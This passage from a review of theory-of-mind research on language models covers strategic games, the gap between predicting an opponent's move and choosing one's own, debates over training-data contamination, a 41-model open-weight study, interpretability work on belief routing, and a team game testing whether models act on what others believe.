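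Because the test balanced true and false statements, LaMDA, an older Google model that answered "true" to everything, scored only 50%. On a test where the right answer never changes, as in the original faux pas test, giving the same answer every time could have earned a perfect score.

### Playing against an opponent

In all of these tests, the model only answers questions about characters. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues made it a participant in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026). They use "mentalization" to mean inferring what others believe and intend and using this to guide one's own choices. They had 251 people and 2,099 model agents play games against computer opponents. The agents were separate runs of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected the models' data between August and October 2025.

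In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a computer plays the employer, who chooses whether to inspect. The computer learns from the player's past choices and predicts how its own choices will change what the player expects. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not significantly different. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned 0.359 and 0.371, because they shirked almost every time.

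When the researchers told these two models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, the models' earnings rose to 0.502 and 0.556. Gemini also earned more with this instruction, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so higher earnings don't necessarily show that the models had started to reason about the employer. Part of the improvement may have come from being less predictable, since groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more.

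The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents that reasoned at different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse. DeepSeek scored lower than people. The comparison favours the models, however, because each prompt included the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds.

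Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategy to the choices. In the inspection game, the strategy that best fitted both people and GPT-5 was one in which the employee considers how their own choices affect the employer's expectations. But simulations of this strategy changed choices in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 did so in 53%. In rock-paper-scissors, different strategies fitted people and GPT-5 best, so similar scores can evidently come from different ways of playing.

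### Same answers, different methods

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree partly because some ask whether a model infers the same mental states as people, while others ask whether it uses the same computation to infer them. Suppose that people see an action A and use some mental computation f to infer a mental state M. A model sees the same action and uses its own computation f′ to infer M′. A human-level score shows that M′ matches M on the test, but not that f′ matches f.

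Their example is the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching the dot when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the mirror test could still be a good test for children.

A language model could use a similar trick. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might use only the fact that forks are usually in kitchens to predict that Anne will look there. Hu and colleagues add that developers of closed models can correct failures one by one, like adding entries to a multiplication table, which raises scores without changing the method.

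For children, there is independent evidence that the tests measure something useful. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) notes that children's scores correlate with milestones in their social development, and that researchers have no comparable evidence for language models.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that most tests measure only literal theory of mind, their term for the ability to predict what someone will do. They contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour accordingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

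In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. LLaMA-2 70B predicted the move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, it would have fallen about 0.05 points a round short of perfect play. Instead it fell 0.97 points a round short, about as bad as playing at random.

It is less clear that the models did poorly because they lacked theory of mind. When the researchers told LLaMA-3 70B the opponent's next move, it still fell 0.24 points a round short, while a simple learning program without this help fell only 0.08 short. Since LLaMA-3 already knew the opponent's move, this shortfall came from difficulty choosing its own move rather than predicting the opponent's.

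Newer models have also narrowed the gap. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell only 0.07 points short against the same simple opponents, and GPT-5 later did well against much more demanding ones. But the DeepSeek model correctly predicted only 64% of the moves, and it fell 0.91 points short against an opponent that reacted to its play. A model can therefore play well without predicting well, or the reverse, which supports Riemer and colleagues' case for measuring the two abilities separately.

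Street and colleagues give the best reply to these objections, drawing on work by Millière and Rathkopf. They point out that people's test scores don't always match their underlying abilities either. For example, autistic people often pass explicit theory-of-mind tests but struggle to apply the same reasoning spontaneously. They also argue that denying that a model has an ability merely because its method differs from ours would be a bias in favour of humans. The method should be judged by whether it is general and robust.

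This reply to the demand for matching computations is persuasive, particularly since psychologists have not agreed on which computation people use. Hu and colleagues list several candidates, including working backwards from a theory of how minds cause actions and simulating what one would do oneself. But the reply does not justify relying on scores alone. The robot would fail if someone painted the dot blue, and LLaMA2-70B failed when the speaker knew the facts. GPT-4 passed that check in 2023 but failed several of Ullman's alterations, so whatever method it used was not yet very general.

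## Whether training data explain the scores

Kosinski and his critics agree that a model learns to answer false-belief questions from its training data, but they disagree about what it learns. The question is hard to settle because the developers of the best-known models keep their training data secret.

### Three different claims

The claim that training data explain a high score may mean that the data contained the test items, that they contained many stories of the same form, or that the developer deliberately trained the model on such tests. Critics often fail to distinguish these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

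Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, end up in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that this can happen when a developer collects a public file of test questions, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the items. Researchers without access can compare scores on new and published items, as Strachan and colleagues did, or check whether a model can recite the test. *MuSeToM* (2026), which builds on stories from two older tests, gave models the name of each test and asked for an example from it, and also asked them to continue a story from its first sentence. It found no direct contamination in the stories it sampled, but this check would miss a model that remembered a story's plot and not its wording.

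A third option is to write a new test. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues did this in 2024, and GPT-4 scored above chance but about ten percentage points below people on every task. Memorising test items is therefore unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's success on other tests.

Hardly anyone disputes that the training data contain many stories of the same form as the test stories. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, searched four open collections of training text. The largest contains the phrase "theory of mind" 178,625 times and "put the ball in the box" 2,406 times. The question is whether a model learned more from such text than a standard plot, and altered stories are one way to test this. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B. When the story said that Natalie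 had left the room, ChatGPT correctly answered that she would look in box A. It gave the same answer when she had been there all along, and explained that she "did not witness" the move.

The claim that a developer deliberately trained a model on the test stories is the hardest to prove from outside. The best evidence would be the developer's own records. Mistakes on altered stories are not enough, because a model that learned the plot from the web would make the same mistakes as one deliberately trained on it.

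### What Kosinski's precautions rule out

In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski reports that a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories in August 2021, and that the models' training data predate September 2021. He revised the stories in June and November 2023, so the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cannot have memorised the final wording. This is a good defence against the claim that the models had already read his items.

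A cut-off date for the main body of training text doesn't rule out that GPT-4 was trained on some of Kosinski's stories. Developers continue to train a model after collecting that text, using worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. Kosinski had also tried stories on OpenAI's earlier models, and he posted his first preprint in February 2023, before the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came out. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on any of this material.

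The public release matters much more for later models. Kosinski has posted both the original and the final tasks online, and many papers retell the story of Sam's popcorn. If a model from 2026 solved all 40 tasks, the score alone would not show whether it had worked out the answers or seen them in its training data.

Kosinski answers the claim that models learned the form of the stories by pointing to his controls and reversals, which a memorised answer would fail. He concludes that "a ToM-like ability would be necessary" to adapt a memorised solution to all eight scenarios. This seems too strong, because the reversals require only a plot with two blanks to fill in, and all 20 tasks of each type use the same three kinds of control. A model could pass by learning the plot and its usual variations, which is more than memorising answers but less than a general ability to track beliefs.

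Kosinski also replies that exposure to similar tasks is "inevitable and central to our argument". He argues that theory of mind could emerge from training on text full of people with differing beliefs. Finding thousands of false-belief stories in the training data would therefore not refute him, because on his account the model would have learned from such stories.

This is a fair answer to critics who treat any exposure as cheating. But it also means that both sides expect models to succeed on new stories of a familiar form, so such success cannot settle the dispute. A useful test must use stories where knowing the plot and tracking the character's belief lead to different answers.

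### Emergence and secret data

Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers would have to rule out training on related datasets, online descriptions of psychological tests and conversations with users to show that theory of mind has emerged in a language model. Because nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the GPT models, they call claims of emergence "unfounded", and "unfalsifiable" without the training data.

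Shapira and colleagues tried to measure leakage using SocialIQa, a test about everyday social situations, such as how an audience feels about a boy who plays the hero in a school play. Besides the public questions, the test has a second set that its creators had kept secret. Shapira and colleagues drew 11 random samples of 100 questions from each set and gave them to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that had trained on the public questions should do better on those than on the secret ones. They found no significant difference and called the result inconclusive.

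The result is modest evidence that the models had not memorised the answers. It doesn't show whether they had learned the general style of the questions, since that would help equally with both sets. SocialIQa also isn't a false-belief test, so the result may not carry over to stories like Kosinski's.

Shapira and colleagues also noticed that the best model scores tended to be higher on older tests. Models may have had more chances to train on those tests, but researchers also write harder tests as models improve. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. BIG-bench contains the logical questions about who knows or thinks what, on which GPT-4 scored only 43%. If the training data included those questions, they did little to improve GPT-4's score.

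The argument about secrecy is sound for GPT-4, but the same secrecy prevents critics from showing that contamination produced the scores. Emergence could still be tested with an open model. Researchers could remove the false-belief stories from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it still passed. This would be a direct test, though it would be expensive and finding every such story would be hard.

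### Pang and colleagues' letter

In July 2025, PNAS published a letter in which Pang and colleagues borrow Morgan's canon, a rule from animal research against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do. They accept that the rule itself may lack justification, but they want researchers to rule out associative learning, in which a system links things that regularly occur together, before crediting a model with theory of mind. People who have theory of mind wrote the training text and rated the models' answers, so the patterns in this material might contain enough of the logic for a model to pass a test.

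Pang and colleagues think developers probably trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks, because scores jumped so suddenly. They predict that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, and they propose testing this with a transparent container. Ullman had already run that test in February 2023, and Shapira and colleagues had repeated it with more stories. Kosinski discusses the result in the paper that Pang and colleagues are responding to.

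GPT-4 did badly on the transparent containers, as the letter predicts for a model with explicit training. But it would also do badly if it had learned the standard plot from ordinary web text, or if it had trouble inferring that a person who looks at something knows what it is. The test therefore cannot distinguish deliberate training from these other explanations.

Another proposal is to train an older model further and see whether its score improves greatly. An improvement would show that the data can produce the scores, but Kosinski already believes that. The letter's most useful suggestion is to write tests with "radically different patterns (not just novel particulars)" from those in the published literature. Swapping popcorn for ice cream in a published test, for example, would not make it different enough. Kosinski does not seem to have published a reply.

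### Forty-one open models

Researchers can avoid some of the secrecy by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 of them from five families on 192 passages, made up of 12 unexpected transfer stories in 16 versions each. In half of the passages, the first character is present when someone moves the object. The versions also vary which place is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence reads "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Because the order varies and every passage mentions both places twice, favoring the most recent or most frequent word does not help.

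For each passage, the researchers calculated

log P(start) − log P(end),

where P is the probability the model gives to a word, "start" is the place where the character left the object and "end" is where it is now. The result should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if the character saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the figure changed significantly in the right direction depending on what the character knew. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 613 human participants, who completed one passage each, were right 82.7% of the time. Models' accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) made a clear difference.

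Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the object's original location after "thinks" than after "looks for". "Thinks" seems to hint that the belief is wrong, as Kosinski suspected when he added indirect prompts to his first tests. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models, so patterns in language could explain it. But whether the character had seen the object being moved affected people far more than any model.

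These results suggest that the models learned a weak sensitivity to what characters know. The balanced wording rules out the simplest shortcuts, but the models could still use a phrase such as "while David is gone" as a cue, since all the stories have the same basic structure. The results are also hard to reconcile with Kosinski's comparison to children, because these models trained on far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime and still did worse than people.

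The stories were new when Trott used them in an earlier study, in 2023, but most of the 41 models came out after that, and some may have had the stories in their training data. If so, it did not bring them up to the human score. The 41-model study leaves out the leading closed models, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 did so well on Kosinski's tasks.

### Belief and reality inside a model

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can also study its internal activity as it answers. Zhu and colleagues could identify a character's belief from this activity using classifiers, but a model may not use all the information a classifier can detect. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, changed the activity to see whether the answer changed too.

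The researchers first checked that the models could do a simple task without shortcuts. In the task, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna painting, so she should think the cup is blue. The researchers varied the order of the painters to catch models that repeat the last colour. Three models with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable or gave answers that depended on the order, while three with 7 billion were right in either order. When Carol saw the other painter instead, Qwen2.5-7B switched its answer in 99% of 200 cases.

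For the main experiments, the text states that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red. A model has to answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. Steele and colleagues copied small parts of a model's activity from one text to another and found two parts with different jobs:

- The "value slot" holds a colour. Copying it from a text with a different colour changes the answer to that colour, whether the question is about Anna's belief or about the cup.
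- The "router" acts at the end of the question and selects between belief and reality. Copying it made the model switch between the two colours already in its own text, in every case, without bringing in a colour from the other text.

Belief and reality have separate routers. When the researchers removed the belief router from the model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

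This is better evidence for a learned mechanism than for memorised answers, because the same switch works whatever the colours are. In one model it also worked when "reckons" or "is convinced" replaced "believes". But the mechanism may not be specific to other minds, since a companion paper by the same team reports that it also keeps fictional and counterfactual statements apart from real ones. The text in these experiments also stated either what Anna believes or whom Carol sees, so they barely test the step from looking to knowing, which gave GPT-4 trouble.

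The study also weakens Pang and colleagues' argument from sudden jumps. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94%. But the basic version was almost always right when the prompt led it through the two steps, even without instructions for choosing the answer. Instruction tuning may therefore have taught the model when to use an ability it already had. This shows that a sudden jump need not mean that a developer taught a model the test, though it doesn't show how GPT-4 improved.

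### A game instead of a story

Ackerman's test comes closer to the unfamiliar patterns that Pang and colleagues asked for. The model plays a text game with one teammate against one or two opponents. It reads about players entering and leaving a room and moving objects between a bag, a box and a basket. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can pass without a penalty, or it can ask another player about a container or tell another player what is in it, either of which loses half a point.

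Suppose the teammate left the room before someone replaced the apple in the bag with a ball. If the teammate has to name the contents, the model should tell them about the ball. If the teammate already has the right belief, the model should pass to save the half-point.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, ten times each, along with ten people. The people did well on all four kinds of judgement. The table shows results for the more successful models when they had to act without reasoning first. Choosing the same action every time would score 50%.

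| What the model has to judge | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of seven models | Average when the prompt lists who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its teammate knows the contents | 98% | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 98% | 60% | 64% | 97% |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 78% | 54% | 61% | 77% |
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 50% | 50% | 53% | 92% |

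With reasoning, the best models did almost perfectly on all four. Ackerman writes in the summary that without reasoning, every model from before mid-2025 failed every task, but the detailed results show that GPT-4o, from 2024, got 90% on whether its teammate knew the contents.

When models answered without reasoning, a typical mistake was to tell the teammate something the teammate already believed. This suggests they followed a crude rule of helping whoever has to answer. But models did worse when the players' knowledge changed more often, and not consistently worse when the story merely contained more events, as one would expect if the models were tracking what the players knew.

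When Ackerman asked six of the models to say what a mistaken teammate believed, they were right 99.7% of the time. They also usually chose the right action when the prompt listed who knew what. They did poorly when they had to work out the beliefs and act on them in a single step. A high score on the familiar question therefore overstates how well a model can use the answer, but the low scores in the game don't show that the model had merely memorised it.

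The failures on self-knowledge need more cautious interpretation. In a typical scenario, the model sees an apple go into a box and then leaves while other players stay behind. Ackerman counts it as correct to ask the teammate what is in the box now. But asking costs half a point, so the model can gain at most half a point, even if the teammate is truthful. If it passes and answers "apple", its expected gain equals the probability that the apple is still there. Passing is the better choice whenever that probability is above one half, and the story gives no sign that anyone moved the apple. However, the models were right only 61.5% of the time when Ackerman simply asked whether they knew the contents for certain, so the scoring cannot fully explain the failures.

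To check how new the test was, Ackerman searched for 12 phrases from the game in the four open collections, about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Most were rare or absent. The plot is more familiar, since a player still leaves the room and misses what happens to an object. The main novelty is that the model has to decide what to do about it.
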